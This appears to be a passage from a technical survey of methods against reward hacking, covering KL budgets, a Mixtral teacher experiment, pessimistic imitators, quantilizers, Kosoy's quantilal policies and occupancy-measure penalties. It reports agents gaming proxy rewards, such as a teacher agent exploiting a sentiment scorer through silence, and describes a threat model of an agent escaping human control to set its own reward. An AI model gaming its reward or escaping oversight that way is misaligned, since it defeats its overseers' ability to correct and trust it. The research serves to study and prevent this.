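The amount of training data does not appear in the limit. It matters only indirectly, because as simple new events occur, the ones still to come take more code to describe. This happens extraordinarily slowly, since reaching a certain time step is itself an event, and some very distant steps have short descriptions, such as "step 10 to the power of 100". Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of any event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that enormous datasets don't include.

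One reply is that a mild optimizer rarely creates strange situations, so if it were the only powerful system around, it would mostly face familiar ones. This makes unfamiliar situations rarer, but weather, other people and the passing of time still produce some.

The theorem alone does not show that near-maximal reward is dangerous. To reach that conclusion, Cohen and colleagues also assume that an agent could permanently secure the highest reward only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself, which they find fairly plausible.

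The size of Δ is also uncertain. They call the fixed part small, but it includes code for a search procedure and for Bayes' rule. If Δ were 300 bits, the limit would be 208 nats, and the theorem would imply nothing about an agent with a lifetime budget of 20 nats. Long-lived agents are unlikely to have such a tight budget, though, since even 0.01 nats per token comes to 10,000 nats over a million tokens.

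### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute exactly, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student. The unmodified Mixtral base model wrote the student's replies and was also the base policy for the teacher. After each reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1. Each chat lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat. The researchers trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to collect much reward.

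The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one chat. If a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 8, the chat has room for 6 friendly exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 silent ones, worth 16.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The agent also used part of the budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used nearly the whole budget making silence more likely.

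Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of chats. The table shows how often it favoured the teacher that had been trained less, in percent:

| Pair | Less trained teacher was "better" | Less trained teacher was "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7 | 96.0 |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3 | 85.7 |

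Cohen and colleagues then continued training with 512-token chats and the same total budgets. This halved the budget per token, but the teacher's behaviour moved no closer to the base model's. The agent with the 10-nat budget left about the same share of its messages empty as before, and the agent with the 20-nat budget left more of them empty.

Cohen and colleagues infer that the agent had moved further from real human conversation than from Mixtral. A 10-nat budget lets the agent make certain an event that has a one-in-22,000 chance under Mixtral, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just apologized for being a bother. Their doubt rests on a guess about Mixtral's training data. Web text contains broken transcripts with blank turns, so Mixtral may have learned some of the silence faithfully. In that case,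 Mixtral imitated its training text better than they suppose, and the problem was that the text was never a trusted policy.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple behaviour that people would rarely choose, with little KL divergence from the imitator. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward-seeking, so the result does not test the claim that reward-seeking policies are simple because they seek reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

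### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that gives an action nonzero probability only if every plausible model of the person does. Cohen and Hutter had developed this pessimistic imitator with Neel Nanda in 2022. It ranks the candidate models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with whatever probability is left over.

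Suppose three models of the careful pilot are still plausible when the first night race begins:

| | Weight | Finishes | Goes to the lagoon | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | – |
| Model C | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | – | 0.967 | 0.033 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ordinary imitator averages the three models and leaves a 3.3 percent chance of the lagoon, which an agent could amplify. The pessimistic imitator reduces that chance to zero, which is correct if model C is right about the pilot.

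Because the pessimistic imitator takes the minimum probability across the models it keeps, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, as long as the true model of the person is among them. Dividing the agent's probability for an action by the imitator's therefore gives at least as large a ratio as dividing it by the person's, so KL(agent‖imitator) is at least KL(agent‖person). An agent within a 20-nat budget of the imitator is also within 20 nats of the person, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Likewise, if a quantilizer's probabilities are at most 1/q times the imitator's, they are at most 1/q times the person's.

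If α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A program that captures how a person behaves is probably very long, so its starting weight is tiny, and α must be even smaller. With such a small α, the imitator keeps a vast number of unlikely models, and any one of them can block an action. Early on, they may block every action, so the agent must be allowed not to act.

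The need for help does fade, but it can fade slowly. The 2022 work proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. A probability of t^(−0.4) at step t would satisfy this, and the system would still ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

Nobody can build this imitator yet, because it would have to track the weights of all possible programs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. Models trained on similar text may share the same gaps. Even a perfect version would protect only against things the demonstrators never attempt, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to limit how far a system can surpass people.

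### Pessimism in the reward instead

Later work has tried building similar caution into the reward model, which is easier. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a proxy reward model to err towards low scores, then training language models with PPO against both the original and the pessimistic version. A KL penalty greatly improved results with the original reward model, but the policy trained against the pessimistic one did better without the penalty, even though it ended up far from its reference.

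If a reward model never overrates an answer, a high score guarantees at least that much true utility, and the policy's starting point matters much less. But this must hold for every output the policy might find, including kinds that no human comparison covered. The experiment measured how often the trained models' answers won comparisons, which tests average quality. A reward model could do well on that test and still overrate a rare, harmful answer.

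## Quantilizing over many steps

A quantilizer's bound on hidden cost covers one draw from the base distribution. A boat race or a year of trading involves many decisions, and a system that quantilizes each decision separately makes a new draw each time. Whether the bound still holds over the whole sequence depends on how the harm occurs.

Suppose a system trades shares every day. The base distribution γ is what human traders do, and they sell heavily on 5 percent of days. Heavy selling has the highest expected profit, which is the proxy reward, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sells heavily on half of all days.

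If each day of heavy selling does its own damage, the damage adds up. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so over n days:

E_Q[C₁ + … + Cₙ] ≤ E_γ[C₁]/q + … + E_γ[Cₙ]/q = E_γ[C₁ + … + Cₙ] / q

The total cost is at most 1/q times the human traders' total, however many days there are. Taylor's paper covers this case, which requires the days to be independent, meaning that today's trades don't change the options or costs on later days.

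Now suppose the damage comes from a pattern, such as a market crash that happens only after heavy selling on ten days in a row. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the ratios multiply too:

| What does the damage | Human traders | Quantilizing each day, q = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day of heavy selling costs 1 | 0.5 on average over ten days | 5 on average | 10 times |
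| Heavy selling on two particular days | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4 | 100 times |
| Heavy selling on five particular days | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 32 | 100,000 times |
| Heavy selling on all ten days | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 1,024 | 10 billion times |

The system keeps to the 1/q limit every day. This is probably the main reason MIRI remarked that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Quantilizing actions or whole plans

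The designers can avoid the multiplication by treating a whole ten-day plan as one action. The system then draws complete plans from γ, ranks them by total profit and picks one at random from the top tenth. No plan becomes more than 10 times as likely as under γ, so the probability of the crash in any ten-day period is at most one in a trillion.

The drawback is weaker optimization for the same amount of search. If daily profits under γ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ten-day totals have a standard deviation of only about 3.2, because good and bad days partly cancel.

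| What the system quantilizes | q | Cap on the ratio for a ten-day plan | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plans | 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Whole plans | 0.01 | 100 | 8.4 |
| Each day | 0.63 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Each day | 0.1 | 10 billion | 17.5 |
| Whole plans | 1 in 26 million | 26 million | 17.5 |

Quantilizing whole plans earns more for the same cap, and reaches the same profit with a cap nearly 400 times lower. But to find one plan in the top 26-millionth, a program has to draw and score about 26 million plans, or 260 million days of trading. Quantilizing each day reaches the same profit after scoring roughly 10 candidates a day, 100 in all. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that quantilizing takes so much computation for the advantage it brings that it may not be competitive, even if it is safer than other methods of equal power.

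The search is hardest where people would most want help, because a brilliant plan that needs ten unusual moves is as rare under γ as a disastrous one that needs ten. Drawing whole plans also requires predicting how the market would respond to each one, whereas a system that chooses day by day can observe the market's response before choosing again.

Language models can also be quantilized over individual tokens or over complete answers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* proposes a compromise that takes less computation than searching through complete answers. A classifier reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts how safe the finished answer will be for each possible next token. The model then samples only from tokens whose prediction exceeds a threshold. Each choice therefore takes the whole answer into account, and the filtered model is safer on average than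 the original. But the filter raises the probability of every token it lets through, so the ratios of filtered to original probability still multiply along any harmful answer that the classifier mistakes for a safe one.

### KL divergence over a whole trajectory

KL divergence adds up over steps where ratios multiply, because it is an average of logarithms. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* writes the probability of a history as a product with one group of factors per step: the probability that the policy takes the action, then the probabilities of how the world responds. The world responds in the same way to π and to γ, so its factors cancel in the ratio and only the policies' own choices remain. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the histories that π produces gives the chain rule:

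KL(π‖γ over whole histories) = Σ E_π[ KL( π(·|h) ‖ γ(·|h) ) ], summed over steps, where h is the history before each step

So the divergence of a trajectory is the sum of the divergences at each step, each averaged over the situations that the new policy reaches, not those the trusted policy would reach. For the trader that quantilizes each day with q = 0.1, the divergence grows by ln 10, about 2.3 nats, per day, and reaches about 23 nats after ten days.

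A small average divergence per step can hide a serious change in behavior. Suppose a trading system sells heavily every day in 1 percent of ten-day periods, and otherwise trades exactly as people do. A crash caused by ten straight days of heavy selling goes from once in 10 trillion periods to once in 100, but the total divergence is only 0.24 nats, or 0.024 per day. After three days of heavy selling, the system is almost certain to continue, and its divergence is then nearly 3 nats a day. Only about one period in 100 reaches that point, so each of those days adds about 0.03 nats to the expected total.

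The per-step average can also fall without the system becoming any safer. If the system follows those ten days with 90 days of ordinary trading, the average drops to 0.0024 nats per day, but the total is unchanged and the crash is as likely as before. Recording trades by the hour instead of by the day would also lower the average without changing the total. For a language model the step is a token, which is why longer chats lowered the budget per token in Cohen and colleagues' teacher experiment without restraining the teacher more tightly.

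### Kosoy's quantilal policies

Even when the total harm is the sum of the harm at each step, it can exceed the 1/q bound if the agent's choices affect which situations it faces later. Suppose that a CoastRunners player on the course has a 1 percent chance each second of turning into the lagoon, and a player in the lagoon has a 50 percent chance each second of leaving. Players then spend about 2 percent of their time in the lagoon. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh every second has a 10 percent chance each second of turning in. It then never leaves, because staying scores higher than leaving and players stay half the time, so staying fills the whole top 10 percent of their choices. In a long game it spends nearly all its time in the lagoon, about 51 times the players' share, even though no single choice is more than 10 times as likely as it is for players.

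Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed a version of quantilization for this kind of problem. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and actions and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The designers know the proxy reward R(s) of each state s. They don't know its penalty, but they know that penalties are never negative and average at most k under the base policy.

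Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s (an occupancy measure), with later steps counting for less according to the discount factor d. As with Taylor's quantilizer, the worst an opponent can do is put the whole penalty where the ratio is largest, so the policy's guaranteed value is:

Σ Z_π(s)·R(s) − k · (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_γ(s))

A policy that maximizes this is called quantilal. If the agent could divide its time among states however it liked, the optimal distribution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But it has to travel between them, so a quantilal policy generally can't be described by a simple top-fraction rule.

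The penalty has to be independent of history, so a state carries the same penalty whatever the agent did before reaching it. For the ten-day crash, the designers could get around this by making the number of consecutive days of heavy selling part of the state. People would almost never reach the state for a tenth day in a row, so the cap would protect it. But the designers would have to know that consecutive days matter. To cover any pattern of heavy and ordinary days, the state would have to include the full record, which has 1,024 possible values after ten days and more than 10^30 after 100. With the full record in the state, the method amounts to quantilizing whole plans.

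When the assumption holds, the agent doesn't need a memory of its own. Any quantilal policy can be replaced with a stationary one, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In each state, the stationary policy picks each action as often as the original did there on average. It therefore spends the same share of time in each state as the original and has the same guarantee. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to act at random, and the choice of policy can depend on where the agent starts, because the starting state affects where the base policy would have gone.

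Kosoy had earlier given an algorithm that finds a quantilal policy to any desired precision in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The 2018 post finds an exact one by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum under constraints that are also sums. The unknowns are the guaranteed value G and, for every state s and action a, the share of time x(s,a) that the agent spends taking a in s. The program makes G as large as possible under these constraints:

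1. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
2. The time spent in each state matches the time flowing into it: Σ x(t,a) = (1 − d)·start(t) + d·Σ x(s,a)·T(t|s,a). Here start(t) is the probability of starting in t, and T(t|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to t.
3. The agent spends no time in states that the base policy never visits.
4. For every state s that the base policy does visit, G is at most the average reward minus k·Z_π(s)/Z_γ(s). Each of these constraints stands for an opponent who puts the whole penalty on that one state.

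The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the total time in s.

Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning in such a model, but both become impractical when there are too many states. A situation described by 20 features with ten possible values each has 10^20 states, and the program needs a variable for every state-action pair. It also needs the exact transition probabilities, which a system learning from experience doesn't have.

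### When some states report false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* considers an agent that has no human base distribution. The agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 in every state, but in some states the observed reward is wrong, as when a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower.

The paper proves that, without a limit on which observations can be wrong, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent. For every world there is another in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its true reward in the first. The errors can be arranged so that the agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other.

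The researchers therefore assume that at most m of the N states are faulty, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common: for any level h, at most a share h of the states have a true reward below h. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least h, goes there and stays. The guarantee follows in three steps:

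1. At least (1 − h)·N states pass the threshold, and at most m of them are faulty.
2. The agent therefore picks a sound state with probability at least 1 − m/((1 − h)·N), and earns at least h per step there.
3. The product of these two numbers is largest at h = 1 − √(m/N), where the average true reward is at least (1 − √(m/N))².

The loss can reach about 6 percent if one state in 1,000 is faulty, as mentioned earlier, and 19 percent if one in 100 is. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can lose nearly everything, and so can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Randomness helps because the faulty states tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers. It would not help if those states were scattered at random.

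The agent also draws only once and keeps to its choice, so nothing multiplies over time, but a bad draw lasts for the whole run.

The researchers tested this on a small grid. One faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and with a softmax version that picks actions at random but favours those with higher learned values. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column shows the average reward from choosing uniformly among the goal tiles and the faulty tile.

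| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent did about as well as the theory predicts. Each run ends on either a good tile or a worthless one, which would explain the variation between runs.

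In the row with one goal tile, all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they admit the same two tiles and should give the same result, about 0.45. But the true reward fell to 0.049 at the highest threshold, where the agent evidently spent most runs on the faulty tile. The researchers note that the best threshold varies but don't explain why. Perhaps the agent's reward estimates were imperfect. In any case, the agent they ran differed slightly from the one in the proof.

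Few real tasks let an agent collect a high reward by staying in one state. Quantilizing can be extended to other tasks by picking at random among high-scoring policies instead of states, but this gives no good guarantee. If there are many ways into and out of one faulty state, most high-scoring policies may be different routes to the same false reward. In the boat example, these might be many slightly different ways to circle the lagoon.

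The general version of the agent therefore gives each candidate policy a set of states that supply its reward, with no state in more than one set. Each state in a set must supply at least an equal share of the required reward h. The agent then draws a state at random from all the sets together and follows the policy whose set contains it. A policy that collects its reward from many states is more likely to be chosen, and it is safer because a few faulty states can't account for most of its score.

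The guarantee has the same form as before, h·(1 − m/M), where M is the number of states in all the sets, but it is often weak. An agent that spends most of its time travelling gets little reward from any one state, so suitable sets may exist only when h is close to zero. The method also has to evaluate every stationary policy, and a grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10^17 deterministic ones alone. The researchers present the design only as a theoretical construction.

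## Penalizing the states an agent reaches instead of its actions

Kosoy's method limits how much more time an agent spends in any state than the base policy does, but it is impractical in large tasks. In those tasks, developers usually penalize the average KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at each step instead. This penalty is easy to compute, but it can fail to reflect which states those actions lead to.

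### A small swerve and a harmless pedal

Suppose a trusted driver on a cliff road has a one-in-a-million chance each second of steering over the edge. After training, a new policy has a one-in-1,000 chance. The divergence between their choices is only 0.006 nats for each second on the road. In an hour's drive, the trusted driver goes over 0.4 percent of the time and the new policy 97 percent. The average divergence over the hour is just 0.0016 nats per second, because the two policies no longer differ once the car is at the bottom. (The total over the whole trajectory is 5.7 nats, so a limit on the total would register the change.)

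Two policies can also choose very different actions and still reach the same states. A car parked on level ground stays where it is whether or not the driver presses the brake. If the trusted driver presses it 99 percent of the time and the new policy 1 percent, the KL divergence between their choices is 4.5 nats every second.

Occupancy measures, which Kosoy's method uses for states, record where a policy's choices lead. They can also count actions, giving the share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

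Z_π(s,a) = (1 − d) · Σ dᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t), summed over all steps t

As before, d is the discount factor, and the factor 1 − d makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of Z_π(s,a) times the pair's reward. Summing Z_π(s,a) over the actions gives the share of time spent in each state. In the cliff example, the new policy's car spends 73 percent of the hour at the bottom, compared with 0.2 percent for the trusted driver's car. For the parked car, the state-action shares change but the state shares don't.

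### Defining a proxy by its correlation with true utility

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses occupancy measures to define both a reasonable proxy and reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with true utility over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes because people get home sooner when ordinary traffic moves faster. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about situations that the base policy never reaches.

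Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true utility than the base policy. Training on the exact opposite of true utility also gives bad results, but it doesn't count as hacking because that reward isn't a proxy. A policy that earns only slightly more true utility than the base policy isn't hacking either.

A learned reward model can also meet the definition. If its average squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true utility, its correlation with true utility is at least 1 − ε.

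### A lower bound on true improvement

The main theorem concerns how much true utility a policy must gain if its proxy reward rises while its occupancy measure stays close to the base policy's. Let U be the proxy reward, V true utility, and r their correlation under the base policy γ. Let σ_U and σ_V be their standard deviations under γ. Then:

(V_π − V_γ)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ (U_π − U_γ)/σ_U − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ]

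The left side is the gain in true utility, measured in standard deviations. The brackets contain the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of the ratio Z_π/Z_γ under the new policy, minus 1. The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect, because the proxy is then true utility on a different scale wherever the base policy goes.

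The proof is short:

1. Rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.
2. Take the difference U − rV, which is the part of the proxy that true utility doesn't explain. Under the base policy its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 − r².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing from γ to π can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under γ times √χ². The unexplained part therefore rises by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²).
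4. The rest of the proxy's gain must be r times the gain in V. Dividing by r gives the bound.

The best possible guarantee is weaker for a worse proxy, despite the factor 1/r, because the same inequality also limits the proxy's gain. The bound cannot exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, a factor of about 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3 and 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the result by calculating the worst true utility consistent with a given correlation. With U rescaled as in the proof, their bound is:

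(V_π − V_γ)/σ_V ≥ r·U_π − √(1 − r²)·√( χ² − U_π² )

In the boat race, the proxy and true utility have a correlation of 0.62 among the players, because the lagoon is rare but very costly. The table compares both bounds with what actually happens, in points relative to the players:

| Policy | Gain in proxy reward | χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound | Actual change in true utility |
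|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 50 | 6.8 | 0.13 | +2.4 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| Tilted, β = 25 | 12.1 | 0.50 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 23.1 | 3.17 | −9.5 | −8.4 | +15.1 |
| Always the lagoon | 47.1 | 99 | −218 | −151 | −151 |

Both bounds certify the two cautious policies but not the quantilizer, which does best. Taylor's bound did certify the quantilizer, but it used the fact that the proxy omits only costs, which average 2 points among the players. A correlation doesn't determine where the proxy's errors are or whether the proxy is too high or too low there.

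The guarantee also requires that a policy do only things the base policy sometimes does. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward, yet the bound never rises above zero. Maximizing the bound is still safe in such a task, because the base policy itself scores exactly zero.

The designers also have to know r. They could estimate it by judging a sample of situations, but the sample may miss rare disasters, as it may when they set q. If nobody in the sample visits the lagoon, the measured correlation is 1, and the formula removes the penalty.

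A penalty on action probabilities can't give any guarantee of this kind. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a task that works like the cliff road. An agent occasionally leaves a good state for a bad one and can't return, and the proxy ranks the bad state above the good one. The new policy leaves twice as often as the old one. If the horizon is long and leaving is correspondingly rare, the divergence between the two policies' choices is close to zero, but the new policy spends about a third less time in the good state. The proof covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family, however the designers scale the penalty.

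For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two penalties are equal. The prompt doesn't depend on the model, so the divergence between occupancy measures equals the average divergence between answers. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ as developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

### Why chi-squared is harder on rare states

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio Z_π/Z_γ, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, minus one. If a policy visits some state 1,000 times as often as the base policy, each visit counts as about 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average.

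The table adds a chi-squared limit to the earlier comparison of worst-case disaster rates. The budget is 99, the chi-squared divergence of a quantilizer with q = 0.01:

| How often people cause the disaster | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Chi-squared budget of 99 | KL budget of ln 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3,200 | 25% |
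| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 18% |

Making the base policy a thousand times safer makes the chi-squared result about 32 times safer, the square root of a thousand. A chi-squared budget therefore protects much better than a KL budget but less well than a quantilizer's cap. The average hidden cost can rise by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under γ, so the designers need a limit on that standard deviation as well as on the average. For a quantilizer, they need only the limit on the average.

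For a single decision, a KL penalty makes an output's probability relative to the base policy grow exponentially with its score. A chi-squared penalty makes it grow linearly and gives outputs below a certain score zero probability, much as a quantilizer does. An extremely high score therefore has less effect under chi-squared. A KL penalty on occupancy measures remains vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors, whereas a chi-squared penalty limits the proxy's gain whenever the proxy's variance under the base policy is finite.

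Audrey Huang and colleagues had also proposed chi-squared in 2024 as a better-founded penalty for language models. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, learns from a fixed set of human preferences, somewhat like DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical. Their own method trains by reinforcement learning and isn't limited to preference data.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

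Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a neural network acting in a large simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions each one visits.
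2. Train the discriminator to judge which policy a given state-action pair came from. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of Z_π/Z_γ for that pair.
3. Exponentiate the outputs to get the ratios, and average them to estimate χ².
4. Subtract a charge from the proxy reward of each pair, in proportion to its ratio.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

Exponentiating the output also magnifies its errors. To keep training stable, the researchers capped the penalty for any one pair and dropped the most extreme 1 percent of ratios at each end when estimating χ². Training crashed without the cap. These measures weaken the penalty where it matters most in theory, because a rare disaster produces extreme ratios. Once the penalty reaches its cap, a large enough proxy reward can outweigh it.

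The discriminator must also be accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues found its output close to the true value on a glucose-control task. But Liu and colleagues report that ORPO trains the discriminator too little in each round, and that the resulting policies still reached states the base policy never visits. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. They detected none in two of their tasks, but suspect that the discriminator may have missed them.

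### Results in five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings:

| Task | True utility | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes | Rewards average speed, so cars block an on-ramp to keep the highway moving | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Balanced lockdown policy | Leaves out political costs | Imitates real and hand-written government strategies |
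| Glucose | A diabetic patient's health | Puts the cost of insulin first | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
| Language model | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Uses a reward model with 70 million | Learned from example answers |
| Tomato grid | Number of tomatoes watered | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered | Trained on true utility, with 10 percent random actions |

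They tried many penalty strengths, with five runs for each. The next table shows the median true utility at the strength they report for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
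| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State penalty, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State penalty, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action penalty, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true utility | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

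Every policy trained without a penalty did far worse than its base policy. The state-action occupancy penalties beat both action penalties in all four tasks where the two kinds differ. In glucose control, the action penalties brought no improvement, while the best occupancy penalty closed about 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on true utility. In the pandemic task, occupancy penalties closed at most about a fifth of the corresponding gap.

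Chi-squared has a less consistent advantage. State-action chi-squared did best in traffic and glucose control, by small margins, while KL on states alone did best in the pandemic task. In the tomato grid, chi-squared was clearly ahead, though the table understates KL's performance, since the full results include a KL score of 7.62 at a weaker setting.

In the language-model experiments, the two penalties reached similar best scores, but chi-squared beat the base policy over a hundredfold range of penalty strengths, while KL did so at only two neighbouring settings. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's answers over the base policy's answers 52 to 54 percent of the time across the five chi-squared runs. With KL, it preferred them 12 to 54 percent of the time, because the policy hacked the reward in one run.

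Occupancy penalties are also sensitive to strength. In traffic, at half the best strength, some runs went back to blocking the on-ramp. In glucose control, at five times the best strength, the median policy scored −113, well below the base policy that the penalty was meant to keep it near. This low score probably reflects errors in estimating or optimizing the penalty. The theorem's recommended strength is σ_U·√(1 − r²). In traffic, glucose control and the tomato grid, the best state-action result for chi-squared came at 0.2·σ_U, which matches that recommendation only if the correlation r is 0.98.

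Liu and colleagues point out that the researchers picked the best regularization strengths by looking at true utility, which designers can't do in practice. Liu and colleagues instead chose the setting with the best worst-case score, which requires only the proxy. Their method had better worst-case scores than ORPO and competitive true utility. The true-utility result is more informative, because their method maximizes the worst case directly.

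### When no penalty strength works

Tuning the penalty strength doesn't help if no strength works. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for such cases in four small grid games. For each game they trained three policies: a safe reference, a policy that hacks the proxy, and an ideal policy trained on true utility. They then checked whether any positive penalty strength would make the ideal policy score higher than the other two.

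Suppose the reference earns 10 points of proxy reward, the ideal policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hack earns 30 at a divergence of 3. The ideal policy beats the reference only if the penalty strength is below 2, since it gains 4 points for 2 units of divergence. It beats the hack only if the strength is above 16, since the hack gains 16 more points for 1 more unit, so no strength satisfies both conditions. If the hack earns more than the ideal policy and is also closer to the reference, a stronger penalty only widens the hack's lead.

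Opryshko and colleagues repeated the check with ten sets of trained policies per game. They turned each trained network into a policy that acts partly at random, either by favouring actions in proportion to the exponential of their learned value (softmax) or by taking a random action 5 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of sets for which some strength worked:

| Policies | Penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
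|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 percent random | √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 percent random | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks appear to give ten times as much reward as diamonds, and no regularization strength worked. Even where some strength worked for each of the ten sets, a single strength might not work for all of them.

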